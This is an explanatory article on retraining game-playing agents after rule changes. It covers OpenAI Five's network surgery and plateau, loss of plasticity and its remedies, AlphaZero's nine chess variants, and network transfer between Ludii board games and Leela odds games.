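Suppose one hero drops the item and an ally picks it up, moving 5 points of reward from the first hero to the second. The team's average doesn't change, so with team spirit at 1 neither hero's reward changes. At 0.3, each hero keeps 70% of its own gain or loss, so the first loses 3.5 points and the second gains 3.5. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that such swings make it harder for the value network to learn what a situation is worth. If they are right, the gradual expansion of OpenAI Five's game had protected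 it from a problem that Rerun had from the start.

A long training history can also leave an agent with outdated habits. After version 0.113 weakened Forgotten Ritual, SpireZero stopped choosing it. Wang and colleagues restored the original card and offered it 156 times, but the agent never took it. During further training, the agent left the card unused for about 200 million decisions, and its preference for the card took 400 to 500 million to recover to half its former level. An agent that learns only from what it tries is unlikely to discover that a bad option has become good. A fresh agent would have tried the card early, when its choices were still largely random.

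### Why OpenAI Five levelled off

Surgery kept a strong agent available through constant changes, but the agent's skill levelled off, and a network trained from scratch surpassed it with a fifth of the compute. OpenAI did not establish why, and comparing one run of each kind is not enough to find out, because the runs differed in much more than surgery.

The OpenAI Five team lacked the resources for separate runs to test settings such as the learning rate, so it also experimented in the main run, changing settings and reversing the changes that failed. In the last days before The International, the developers searched frantically for better settings, a search they later called "designing skyscrapers". At times the system also trained on each piece of game data up to 2.7 times on average, while Rerun used its data about once. In OpenAI's small experiments, using data two or three times could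 halve the speed of learning.

Starting training from the weights of an earlier run, called warm starting, may be harmful in itself. Ash and Adams (2019) studied it in image recognition in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained one network on half of a collection of photographs and then on all of them, and another on all of them from random weights. Both classified the training images perfectly. On new images, the warm-started network was right 74.4% of the time and the fresh one 78.0%. With a harder collection, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%.

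Ash and Adams could close this gap by choosing other learning rates and batch sizes, but the warm-started network then took as long to train as a fresh one. Their shrink and perturb method, which shrinks the old weights and adds a little noise before training continues, worked better. The network kept much of what it had learned and generalised better.

The result for warm-started image classifiers applies only loosely to OpenAI Five, because such a classifier has seen half of its photographs many times, while a self-play agent constantly produces new games. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that modern networks can generally still fit new data after a warm start, but generalise from it less well.

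A network can also lose the ability to fit new data at all, which is part of a wider decline called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in several settings in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). In the setting most like OpenAI's comparison, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same kinds. The continually trained network was better at first, fell behind after 40 kinds, and was 5% less accurate by the end.

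They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, using PPO. When they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the robot got worse at learning to walk with each change. With constant friction, it improved for about three million steps and then got worse, until it failed every attempt. So a network can lose plasticity even when the rules stay the same. In these networks, many units had become dormant, meaning they almost always output zero, and the weights had kept growing.

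Dohare and colleagues prevented most of this with continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces the least useful units in a network. It measures a unit's usefulness by the size of its output times the size of its outgoing weights. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, as did the units OpenAI added by surgery. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates. OpenAI Five received many new units when OpenAI doubled its memory, but that was in August 2018, early in the run.

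The agent later showed a possible symptom of lost plasticity. After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training it with up to 25 heroes. It learned to play the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of human players, but was not improving quickly enough to reach professional level by April. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, or that the new heroes might need better matchmaking or more training time, but had not investigated further.

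### Smaller steps and other remedies

Some networks stop improving even though they can still learn. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) traced one kind of plateau to policy updates that were too large. Each batch of games gives only a noisy estimate of how the policy should change, so an agent that changes its policy a lot after each batch keeps overshooting.

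A single weight can show the effect. Suppose its best value is 0, the true gradient equals its current value, and each gradient measurement is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. With a step size of 0.5, the weight never settles and is typically about 0.58 from its best value. With a step size of 0.05, the typical distance is about 0.16.

Beukman and colleagues took agents that had stopped improving and limited how much their policies could change between batches. The agents immediately began to learn again, so their networks had not been damaged. Collecting more games per batch also helped. With over a million copies of a physics game running in parallel, an agent kept improving for a trillion steps, whereas with standard settings it had levelled off before ten billion.

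It is unclear whether this applies to OpenAI Five. Its batches were at least as large as Rerun's, its final learning rate was lower, and PPO limited both agents' policy changes in the same way. But Beukman and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same data can cause a plateau, and OpenAI Five at times reused its data more than Rerun did. A very low learning rate can also make an agent that is still learning slowly appear to have stopped.

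Wang and colleagues connect large training steps with loss of plasticity. In an early version of SpireZero, trained with conventional steps, nearly half the units went dormant and the weights doubled in size. The researchers copied its behaviour into a fresh network and continued training with steps that changed the policy about 20 times less than usual. After billions of decisions, this network showed no signs of damage. When a game update arrived, a copy with 3.5 billion decisions of training adapted as fast as a freshly made one. Wang and colleagues suggest that steps of the usual size "may help to explain" why Rerun overtook OpenAI Five. SpireZero is far smaller than OpenAI Five, but this is the closest test so far of the idea on real patches.

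Growing weights can also slow learning. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them, so doubling all the weights before such a layer leaves the output unchanged. But a training step of the same size then changes those weights by a smaller proportion. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, calculate that when the weights double in size, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter under plain gradient descent, or to half if the optimiser ignores the gradient's size. They regularly scaled the weights back to their original size, and on a sequence of Atari games their agent did better than one that started with fresh weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) instead raised the effective learning rate after it had decayed, which restored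 some of the network's ability to learn.

OpenAI may have avoided some of the damage by introducing changes gradually. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most experiments switch abruptly from one task to another. Mixing the old and new tasks during the transition, as in OpenAI's annealing, greatly reduced the loss of plasticity.

Remedies for plasticity loss do not always work well together. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods for preserving plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but combining network resets with normalisation worked less well than resets alone. They also found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, which is hard to reconcile with a network gradually losing plasticity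 over ten months.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) concludes that no single factor explains its onset in every setting, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. OpenAI could have helped distinguish between the explanations by counting OpenAI Five's dormant units and testing how quickly its network learned something new compared with a fresh network.

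### Keeping the skill but not the weights

A team can also pass on what an agent has learned without reusing its weights. They train a new network, the student, to choose the same actions as the old agent, its teacher, and then continue with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues did this once with SpireZero. Agarwal and colleagues report that OpenAI did it repeatedly, with changed architectures, in a project on solving a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. Because the student can have any architecture, this method also avoids the obsolete inputs that surgery could not remove.

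Agarwal and colleagues argue that reusing earlier agents should be normal practice in reinforcement learning, and that surgery is too limited because it works only between certain architectures. They tested several alternatives on ten Atari games. The teacher had trained on 400 million frames of each game, and the student could train on 10 million. In their method, QDagger, the student imitated the teacher while also learning from its own score, and the imitation faded out over the first 6 million frames. The student outperformed its teacher in 75% of runs. With other methods, the student often lost much of the teacher's skill once the imitation stopped.

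The teacher and student played the Atari games under the same rules. After a patch, some of the teacher's choices would be wrong, and the student would learn those too. Agarwal and colleagues found that continuing to imitate a weaker teacher held students back, so the imitation would have to end early enough for the student to discover what had changed.

### The end of public play

OpenAI made OpenAI Five available to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. OpenAI then retired it as a competitor.

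Players in the Reddit thread asked the developers to keep OpenAI Five online. It needed only 32 processor cores for a game, so running it was not the obstacle. One player asked whether it could stay on a copy of the current version of Dota 2. The developer nadipity replied that this was possible, but would take maintenance and require players to downgrade their software. On the live game, OpenAI Five would need more training after each patch. Another developer, dfarhi, explained that without this training, its understanding of the game would "fall a little further behind" with each Valve patch.

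## Nine chess variants, each learned from scratch by AlphaZero

Unlike OpenAI, Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind trained a new network from random weights for each of nine chess variants, and a tenth for ordinary chess as a comparison. They wanted to know how each rule change would affect the game, especially how often strong players would draw and how much White would gain from moving first. One of the four authors, Vladimir Kramnik, was world champion from 2000 to 2007 and had been promoting chess without castling as a way to escape the memorised opening analysis that now dominates professional play.

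### The variants and their training

All nine variants keep the usual board, pieces and starting position.

| Variant | Rule change |
|---|---|
| No-castling | Neither player may castle |
| No-castling (10) | Neither player may castle in the first 10 moves |
| Pawn one square | Pawns may never move two squares |
| Stalemate=win | A player who leaves the opponent with no legal move wins, even without giving check |
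| Torpedo | Pawns may move one or two squares from anywhere on the board |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from the third rank as well as the second |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also move back one square, but not behind their starting rank |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also move one square sideways |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces |

Two of these changes also required a change to the 50-move rule. In ordinary chess, a game is a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If every pawn move still restarted the count, a player could postpone the draw forever by moving a pawn back and forth. Backward and forward pawn moves therefore don't restart the count in Pawn-back chess, and sideways moves don't restart it in Pawn-sideways chess.

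Some of the variants already had names, such as Wren's Game for Pawn-back, but nobody had studied any of them in depth.

The training settings were the same for all ten networks: one million training steps, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, with 800 search simulations per move in the self-play games. On average, training used each position from those games only 0.12 times. The paper does not give the number of positions played, but these settings imply it:

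- 1,000,000 × 4,096 ≈ 4.1 billion positions used in training
- 4.1 billion ÷ 0.12 ≈ 34 billion positions played

If the training games were about as long as the later test games, 34 billion positions come to roughly 250 million games per variant.

The researchers' later journal article, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, uses the original AlphaZero's hardware and training configuration. That system's chess run took nine hours on 5,000 processors and, according to VentureBeat, lasted 700,000 steps. At the same pace, a million steps would take about 13 hours, and all ten networks would take less than a week. Each change to the rules would require about 64,000 processor-hours.

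After training, each network played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. AlphaZero plays nearly the same game every time under the same conditions. To vary the games, the researchers had it choose the first 20 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn) at random, favouring moves that the search had visited often. After that, it played its top choice.

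### Draws and the first-move advantage

White's score in the table below is the percentage of games White won plus half the percentage drawn. A score of 50% would mean that moving first brought no advantage.

| Variant | White's score at 1 second per move | White's score at 1 minute per move |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| No-castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Stalemate=win | 53.0% | 51.1% |
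| Semi-torpedo | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Self-capture | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Pawn-sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| No-castling (10) | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Pawn-back | 51.1% | 50.1% |

With 1,000 games per variant, differences of a few tenths of a point in the last column could be due to chance. Torpedo stands out at both speeds.

The ranking by draws is similar. Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No-castling and Stalemate=win had the fewest draws, and Pawn one square and Pawn-back had the most. From the game counts, the researchers calculated that each of the first four had at least a 99.9% probability of being less prone to draws than ordinary chess at one second per move, and at least an 87% probability at one minute.

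Some of these differences are small. Chess players have long debated whether counting stalemate as a win would produce more decisive games at the top level. In AlphaZero's games, this rule reduced draws by 2.4% at one second per move and by 0.8% at one minute per move.

Draws became more common in every variant when AlphaZero had more time. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a sign that perfect play may lead to a draw in all of them, as most experts believe it does in ordinary chess. Some variants may simply be harder to play well.

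### New moves and new piece values

AlphaZero used the new moves often. In Pawn-sideways chess, 11.4% of all moves in the fast games were sideways pawn moves, and 99.6% of games had at least one. Pawns moved backwards in 96.3% of Pawn-back games. In Torpedo chess, the extra two-square moves made up only 2.4% of moves but appeared in 94% of games. In 28.7% of games, a pawn used one to promote.

AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly, so how often it used a move can overstate how much it needed that move. In a winning position, it might capture its own queen for no reason. In Stalemate=win chess, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate, but in many of them AlphaZero could have checkmated instead.

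The new pawn moves also changed what the other pieces were worth. The researchers fitted a simple formula that predicts the result of a game from the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens on each side. Dividing each weight in the formula by the weight for a pawn gives the value of a piece in pawns:

| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
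| No-castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Knights and rooks move the same way in all four games, so the lower values are probably due to pawns becoming stronger. Giving up a knight for two pawns loses 3.05 − 2 = 1.05 pawns' worth of material in ordinary chess but gains 2 − 1.80 = 0.20 in Pawn-sideways chess, where AlphaZero often rated such trades as favourable.

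A network trained on ordinary chess would therefore misjudge material in Pawn-sideways positions, valuing a rook at almost twice as many pawns as it is worth in that variant.

### What happens to the openings

A ban on castling removes the main line of the Berlin Defence. Tomašev and colleagues measured how the ban affected the variety of play by sampling openings from the policy network, calculating how unpredictable the moves were, and converting the result into a number of equally likely openings. For the 20 half-moves after White opens with the king's pawn, that number is 20 billion for the ordinary chess network and 810 billion, about 40 times as many, for the no-castling network.

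When White opens with the king's pawn, removing a legal move gave the players more plausible ways to continue. In ordinary chess, the Berlin lets Black equalise almost by force. Without it, either Black has several defences of similar quality or none is good enough to stand out. When White opens with the king's knight, the ban cut the number of plausible openings by about two thirds.

The Chigorin Defence is considered playable but slightly inferior in ordinary chess, and a rule change can make it much worse. Black plays it by bringing out a knight against the Queen's Gambit, in which White advances the queen's pawn and then the pawn beside it. The researchers had AlphaZero play 1,000 fast games from this opening in ordinary chess and in every variant except Pawn one square, where the opening is illegal. The Pawn-sideways results suggested that White could refute the defence, and White won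 every game in a smaller set played at one minute per move.

White gained a long-term strategic advantage and slowly converted it into a win. A search guided by the classical network could easily miss a loss that develops so slowly.

The effect of a rule change also depends on the opening. Removing castling makes chess more decisive overall and makes the Chigorin harder to defend, but it does not improve White's results against the Dutch Defence. Counting stalemate as a win improves White's results against the Dutch but not against the Chigorin. An agent adapting to a new rule therefore cannot simply become more cautious or more aggressive in every opening.

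### How far the old policy is from the new ones

Tomašev and colleagues also compared the policy networks directly. They sampled openings from one network and measured how much less probable those openings were under another, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up over the whole opening. The divergence of the classical network from the no-castling network, for openings sampled from the latter, was 13.19. That averages 0.66 per half-move over 20 half-moves, and e^(−0.66) is about 0.52, so the classical network typically gives a move about 52% of the probability that the no-castling network gives it.

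The same calculation for the other variants that add no new moves gives:

- 88% for Stalemate=win
- 70% for No-castling (10)
- 36% for Pawn one square

Variants with new moves can be compared with classical chess only by testing their networks on ordinary openings, because the classical network gives the new moves no probability. The Self-capture network typically gives moves from ordinary openings 77% of their original probability, while the Pawn-sideways network gives them 30%.

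These figures understate how suitable the classical network would be in practice, because they include the probability it gives to moves that the variant forbids. In Pawn one square chess, the new network puts 60% of its probability on four first moves, which advance the queen's pawn, the king's pawn or one of two other pawns by one square. The classical network gives these four moves only 13%, but it gives 38% to moving the queen's pawn two squares, which is now illegal. AlphaZero would set the probability of illegal moves to zero and scale up the rest. Removing that one move would raise the four moves' share to 21%, and removing the other two-square moves would raise it further.

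The comparison covers only the policy network's move probabilities in the opening, before any search. AlphaZero's search might correct many of them, but the researchers did not play any games to test this.

### Was it necessary to start again?

The study does not show that training from scratch was necessary, because Tomašev and colleagues neither tested the classical chess network on the variants nor fine-tuned it for them. For SpireZero, the card-game agent, continued training saved nearly all the work of training from scratch after one update and hardly any after another. The chess study does not indicate which of these results a variant such as Torpedo chess would be closer to.

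Training from scratch suited the researchers' purpose because they wanted any difference between two sets of games to come from the rules. Networks that all started from the classical chess network might have kept some of its opening preferences, just as SpireZero kept avoiding a card after it had become good again. The researchers would then have had to separate the effects of the new rule from those of the earlier training.

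A member of a computer chess forum reported a rough version of the missing test in the thread *AlphaZero No Castling Chess*. Two existing networks for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, played 200 games in which Black could not castle. White won 98, drew 95 and lost seven. The old networks could evidently exploit a king that was unable to castle. But neither had trained on the changed game, so the match did not measure how much strength retraining would have added.

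There was also no outside measure of how well the ten new networks played. AlphaZero's original chess network had Stockfish as an opponent, but most of the variants had no strong program or human expert. In *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the researchers assumed each variant's network would play about as well as the classical one, since the rule changes were small and the training was the same. They did not tune the settings for individual variants, although some have more legal moves or longer games.

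AlphaZero drew more when it had more time to think, so a variant's low draw rate could be the result of an undertrained network. The same four variants had the lowest draw rates at both speeds, which is somewhat reassuring, but both sets of games came from the same networks. Training one of the networks for longer and checking whether its variant's ranking changed would have been a better test.

The researchers had Kramnik assess AlphaZero's play instead of testing it against an opponent. He studied the 1,000 slower games for each variant, along with 200 more that began from a range of known openings, and found consistent plans that made sense under the new rules. In No-castling chess, for example, AlphaZero often moves its king to safety step by step and advances an edge pawn to give the rook a way out. In No-castling (10), it chooses slow, closed openings and castles once the ban ends.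 Kramnik could judge that such play was purposeful, but not how close it was to the best possible play.

### Using self-play to test a game's design

The same results can be read in AlphaZero's favour. Because it learns from the rules alone, without human games, it can learn a variant that nobody has mastered. A program that learned by imitating experts could not have started on Pawn-sideways chess, because the variant had no experts. AlphaZero's learning procedure handled all nine rule changes without adjustment, although each network it produced was for one game only.

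This makes self-play useful for designing games. Before AlphaZero, the only way to find out how a new rule affected top-level play was to persuade many strong players to spend years on it. Tomašev and colleagues propose using the same approach to balance other games, including video games, if a strong enough learning system exists for them. Training from scratch requires a full run for each candidate rule, which is practical for nine chess variants but much less so for a publisher that wants to try hundreds of small adjustments before a patch.

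Self-play also can't show a designer whether people will enjoy or understand the game. *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants* quotes Kramnik's verdict on each variant. He called Self-capture "simply an improved version of regular chess", although it only slightly affected AlphaZero's results. He found Pawn-sideways the most "alien" of the nine, and its principles remained "somewhat mysterious" to him even after he studied AlphaZero's games. Chess.com has since made both variants playable, along with Torpedo and No-castling.

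### No-castling chess among human players

Kramnik expected human players to have many more decisive games without castling, at least until they had worked out new openings. In January 2020, thirteen players at a training camp in Chennai played 27 games without castling, and only three were draws, according to ChessBase India's *The first ever no-castling tournament*. This is weak support for his prediction, because these were blitz games (five minutes per player plus three seconds per move) between mostly young players, and such games would produce plenty of decisive results under any rules.

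A no-castling game from Chennai shows how knowledge of normal chess can mislead players. Arjun Kalyan and D. Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024, played the Meran, a well-known opening. Gukesh, playing Black, reached a position that ChessBase India considered clearly better for him in normal chess, where he could have castled. Because he couldn't castle, his king was stuck in the centre. Kalyan sacrificed a bishop to open lines towards it, and Gukesh resigned.

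According to AlphaZero's analysis, both players had made mistakes earlier. On move four, Kalyan brought his king's knight to its usual square, one of the most natural moves in chess, but AlphaZero rates it better to keep that square free for a pawn that can shelter the king. Later, both players missed the right moment to walk their kings to safety. Although these experienced players knew the new rule, they still judged positions as they would in ordinary chess, which is the kind of error one would expect from a network trained on the ordinary game.

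Slower games between stronger players had more draws. In 2021, Kramnik played a four-game no-castling match against Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, at the Dortmund chess festival. Anand won one game and drew the other three. Ahmed (2021), in *Vishy Anand wins No-Castling World Masters against Kramnik*, found this share of draws close to that of regular chess. ChessBase reported that Anand told the festival's spokesman he felt very uncomfortable in this "alien game" because "you want to castle all the time".

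Dortmund then held two tournaments, each with four grandmasters and 12 games. The number of wins in Sparkassen Chess Trophy's *Standings* for 2022 implies that five games were decisive that year. The table in ChessBase India's *Sportland NRW Cup 2023* (2023) implies nine for 2023. Across all three years, 15 of the 28 games (54%) were decisive.

That sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. There is also no comparison with ordinary games between the same players at the same speed. The results are compatible with the AlphaZero finding that no-castling chess is somewhat more decisive, but they do not confirm it.

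The international chess federation, FIDE, now holds a world championship in Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions as another way to avoid memorised openings. FIDE's *Vincent Keymer wins Freestyle Chess Open* lists the players who have qualified for the 2027 event. Tomašev and colleagues left changes to the starting position out of their study.

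## Reusing a trained network in another board game

Tomašev and colleagues never tried their ordinary chess network on the nine variants, but Soemers and colleagues ran that kind of test on other board games. They took networks trained for one game, had them play a different game, and then trained them further on it. The opponent was always a network trained from scratch on the new game.

The games came from Ludii, a program that contained over 500 board games in 2021, all written in the same rule language. Because Ludii represents positions and moves in a consistent format, a program can match the parts of one game's network to the corresponding parts of another's. The agents learned using AlphaZero's method.

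### Fitting a network to a new board

Each filter in a fully convolutional network covers a point and its eight neighbours. The network applies each filter at 25 points on the 5×5 board of Minishogi, a small form of shogi, and can apply it with the same weights at all 81 points of the full 9×9 board. One layer combines only neighbouring points, but these networks had ten blocks of six layers, enough for information to cross a 19×19 board.

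The policy output is a set of grids the size of the board, but the value output has to be a single number on any board. The network therefore summarises each internal grid over the whole board, for example by taking its average, before estimating the value. This step is called global pooling, and KataGo also uses it to handle different sizes of Go board.

### Matching channels from Minishogi to shogi

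Besides board size, the two games differ in their pieces. Minishogi has 10 types and shogi has 14, counting promoted pieces separately. The extra four are the lance, the knight and their promoted forms. Each type needs one input channel (a grid, which DeepMind calls a plane) per player, so a shogi network has eight more channels than a Minishogi network, 38 instead of 30.

To convert the Minishogi network, a program matches channels by what they represent:

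1. Channels that mark the board and the players' captured pieces match in order, because Ludii always lists the board first.
2. Channels for pieces with the same name in both games match each other.
3. For a piece without a namesake, such as the knight, the program compares its written rules with those of every Minishogi piece and picks the one that needs the fewest edits.
4. Move channels match one to one. Both games have 51: one for passing, one for swapping sides, and 49 for combinations of horizontal and vertical distance.

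The program then copies the weights of each matched channel and keeps the layers in between. If the knight's closest match were the silver general, the new network would at first treat a knight as a silver general. The weights of unmatched channels start at zero for zero-shot play and at random values for fine-tuning.

The converted network starts by playing shogi as if it were Minishogi. If the two games differed only in the order of their channels, it would play exactly as before, which was also the aim of OpenAI's surgery.

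Matching works less well between games with different kinds of moves. In Hex or Gomoku, players only place stones, so one channel covers every ordinary move. The program copies that channel 49 times when it transfers a network from such a game to one with moving pieces. When it transfers a network the other way, it discards almost everything the network learned about choosing moves.

Soemers, Mella and colleagues wrote these matching rules once for the whole of Ludii, not for particular pairs of games (*Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, 2024).

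### The experiments

Soemers and colleagues chose nine board games with two to six variants each, 39 in all, and trained a network on each variant for 20 hours, using 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores. Within each game, they tested every network on every other variant, for a total of 150 source-target pairs. In each test, the transferred network played 300 games against the network trained on the target. They then fine-tuned the transferred network on the target for another 20 hours and tested it again. Another 96 pairs had a source and target from different games.

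A score of 50% means the two networks were equally strong, and chance alone can move a score over 300 games by about six points. The table below counts the pairs with clearly good or bad results. It leaves out the game Broken Line, where nearly all the fine-tuned scores within the game were close to 50%, probably because most games were drawn.

| Change | Pairs | Zero-shot score above 50% | Fine-tuned score above 60% | Fine-tuned score below 40% |
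|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger board | 54 | 25 | 42 | 1 |
| Smaller board | 54 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| Square cells to hexagonal, or the reverse (Breakthrough) | 18 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Hex to misère Hex, or the reverse | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| One line-completion game to another | 30 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| One shogi game to another | 12 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Diagonal Hex to Hex | 30 | 0 | 5 | 12 |

### Playing the new game without further training

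Networks often played well on boards larger than the ones they were trained on. The Hex network trained on a 9×9 board won every game against the networks trained on 13×13 and 19×19 boards. But the 19×19 network lost every game on the four smaller boards.

The small-board networks, including the 9×9 network that won on 19×19, may have done well partly because they had trained more. On a small board the network runs faster, Ludii processes moves faster and games end sooner, so these networks completed more training epochs in their 20 hours.

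Results from another agent support this explanation. In *AlphaViT*, Fujita (2024) replaced AlphaZero's usual network with a transformer, which can also handle boards of different sizes. For each game, he trained one network on a small board and one on a large board, using the same number of self-play games for both. He measured their strength in Elo, a rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected score of 91%.

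In Othello, the network trained on 6×6 was 535 points weaker on the 8×8 board than the network trained on 8×8. The 8×8 network was only 144 points weaker than the 6×6 network on the 6×6 board. Connect 4 and Gomoku showed the same pattern. With equal numbers of training games, networks transferred better to a smaller board than to a larger one, the opposite of what Soemers and colleagues found. This is not a direct check of their result, because the two studies used different architectures and mostly different board games.

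The Hex result is useful in practice even if extra training explains it. Someone with 20 hours of computing who wanted a 19×19 Hex player would have done better to train on 9×9.

Networks transferred much less well after other changes. Breakthrough is a race to the far side of the board, and when its cells changed from squares to hexagons or back, no network won more than 3% of its games. Transfers between Hex and misère Hex scored exactly 0% in all ten pairs, as one would expect from value estimates that favour the losing side. Most transfers between different games also scored close to 0%.

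The most striking exception was the Minishogi network, which won 97% of its shogi games without training on shogi. This seems partly due to a weak opponent, because a network trained on Hasami Shogi won 53% of its shogi games. Hasami Shogi uses the shogi board, but each player has only one type of piece, and players capture by trapping an enemy piece between two of their own. A network trained only on that game should not be able to win half its games against a competent shogi player.

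The shogi network had trained for only 20 hours, on much less powerful hardware than DeepMind's. It also lost every game of Minishogi.

### After fine-tuning

A network that fails completely at first can still be a good starting point for fine-tuning. The 11×11 Hex network lost every game of misère Hex before fine-tuning and won 98% afterwards. A likely reason is that both games require recognising which stones form a chain and which gaps the opponent can still close, so fine-tuning only had to reverse what those facts meant for winning.

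Reusing a trained network also worked well in line-completion games, in which players try to form a row of pieces. Connect6 resembles Gomoku, but players need six in a row instead of five and usually place two stones per turn. The Gomoku network won 37% of its Connect6 games at first and 95% after fine-tuning.

By contrast, the Minishogi network's score at shogi fell from 97% to 87% after fine-tuning. The network was still smaller than its opponent, because Soemers and colleagues made each network's hidden layers twice as wide as its input. When they widened its hidden layers to match the opponent's and repeated the experiment, it scored 65%. The other two networks transferred to shogi also did worse when enlarged. Smaller networks train faster, which may have helped them in a 20-hour run.

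Every fine-tuned network had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for 20. The scores therefore show how much an existing network helps someone who already has it. They don't show that training on one game first is the best way to learn another, since an opponent with 40 hours on the target game might have won. The researchers also didn't measure how much sooner a transferred network reached a given level.

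On smaller boards, starting from a trained network often brought no benefit. In 37 of the 54 pairs, the fine-tuned network scored between 40% and 60%, perhaps because 20 hours of training was enough to learn the smaller game well from scratch.

### When the old network gets in the way

Negative transfer, in which a network ends up worse than one trained from scratch, was most common in transfers from Diagonal Hex to Hex. In Diagonal Hex, only diagonal connections count towards the winning chain. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules of the two games may differ too much for reliable transfer. They also point out that ties are common in some variants of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the value network may have learned to predict the wrong results.

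But the difference in rules cannot be the whole explanation. Five Diagonal Hex networks, each trained on a different board size, were transferred to 13×13 Hex. After fine-tuning, the three trained on smaller boards won at least 97% of their games, while the two trained on 13×13 and 19×19 boards won none. Those two had also played Diagonal Hex poorly, losing every game on their own board sizes to the network trained on 11×11. The quality of the source network seems to have mattered more in these transfers than the change of rules.

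The rerun with equal network sizes also happened to test how repeatable these results are, because the Diagonal Hex and Hex networks were already the same size. The two networks from large boards again won no games of 13×13 Hex, and the other three won at least 87%. Other scores changed a great deal. The 7×7 Diagonal Hex network scored 15% at 11×11 Hex in one run and 56% in the other. Most scores come from a single training run, so the broad patterns are more trustworthy than any individual score.

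Soemers and colleagues also tried resetting the network's final layers before fine-tuning, so that it would start with a less biased policy. This made little difference overall.

### How much training time transfer saves

In *Knowledge Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Agents in General Game Playing*, McEwan and Thielscher measured the time saved by counting how many rounds of training an agent with a reused network needed to play as well as an agent trained from scratch did once it had stopped improving. They judged playing strength by wins against a standard search program.

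| New game | Rounds with transfer | Rounds from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 in which a zigzag of four also wins | 150 | 400 |
| Connect-5 | 500 | 2,700 |
| Breakthrough with the goal inverted | 150 | 1,500 |
| Nim with different piles | 300 | 500 |

Each round took between 20 and 80 seconds of self-play, so the 2,200 rounds saved on Connect-5 would have taken 12 to 49 hours. These figures are for the best transfer settings and exclude the time spent training the original network.

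When the new game was a close variant of the original, keeping the weights of the layer that chooses moves worked best. For distant variants, it worked better to reset that layer and start from a partly trained network, which had less to unlearn.

The size of this agent's input depends on the written rules of the game, so it changes with the board size. McEwan and Thielscher added layers to convert the new input to the old format, but on 5×6 and 4×7 Breakthrough boards the retrained agents performed worse than new ones for several hundred rounds. Fully convolutional networks avoid the mismatch in input size.

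Training a single network to imitate experts in several games, then using it as the starting point, beat the other transfer methods in 14 of 16 variants. Once the experts existed, the imitation training took only about as long as six ordinary rounds.

Fujita trained networks briefly on small boards, then transferred them to large boards and trained them there for up to 3,000 rounds. In Gomoku, the transferred networks stayed ahead throughout of networks trained from scratch. In Othello, their advantage was mostly in the early rounds, and in Connect 4 they had little or none. Starting from a transferred network can therefore save training time without making the final agent stronger.

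### Leela Chess Zero with missing pieces

Developers have fine-tuned Leela Chess Zero networks for odds games, in which one side starts without some of its pieces. The moves and the aim stay the same, but the network has to play well from positions that it would normally evaluate as lost.

The developers first relied on Contempt, a setting that makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they then fine-tuned networks on knight-odds games between the program with Contempt and an engine that imitates strong human players. Playing without a knight, a fine-tuned network beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses. Another program, Komodo Dragon, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in three earlier matches of this kind against grandmasters.

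According to a post in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, networks trained for specific odds are much stronger than the standard network with Contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the new network needs less search to find reasonable moves and can handle almost any combination of missing pieces.

One of these networks also played well with a handicap it had not been specially trained for. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes blitz games in which a network trained for rook odds started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. It scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong titled players. With slightly more time per move, grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually beat it by 20 points to 14.

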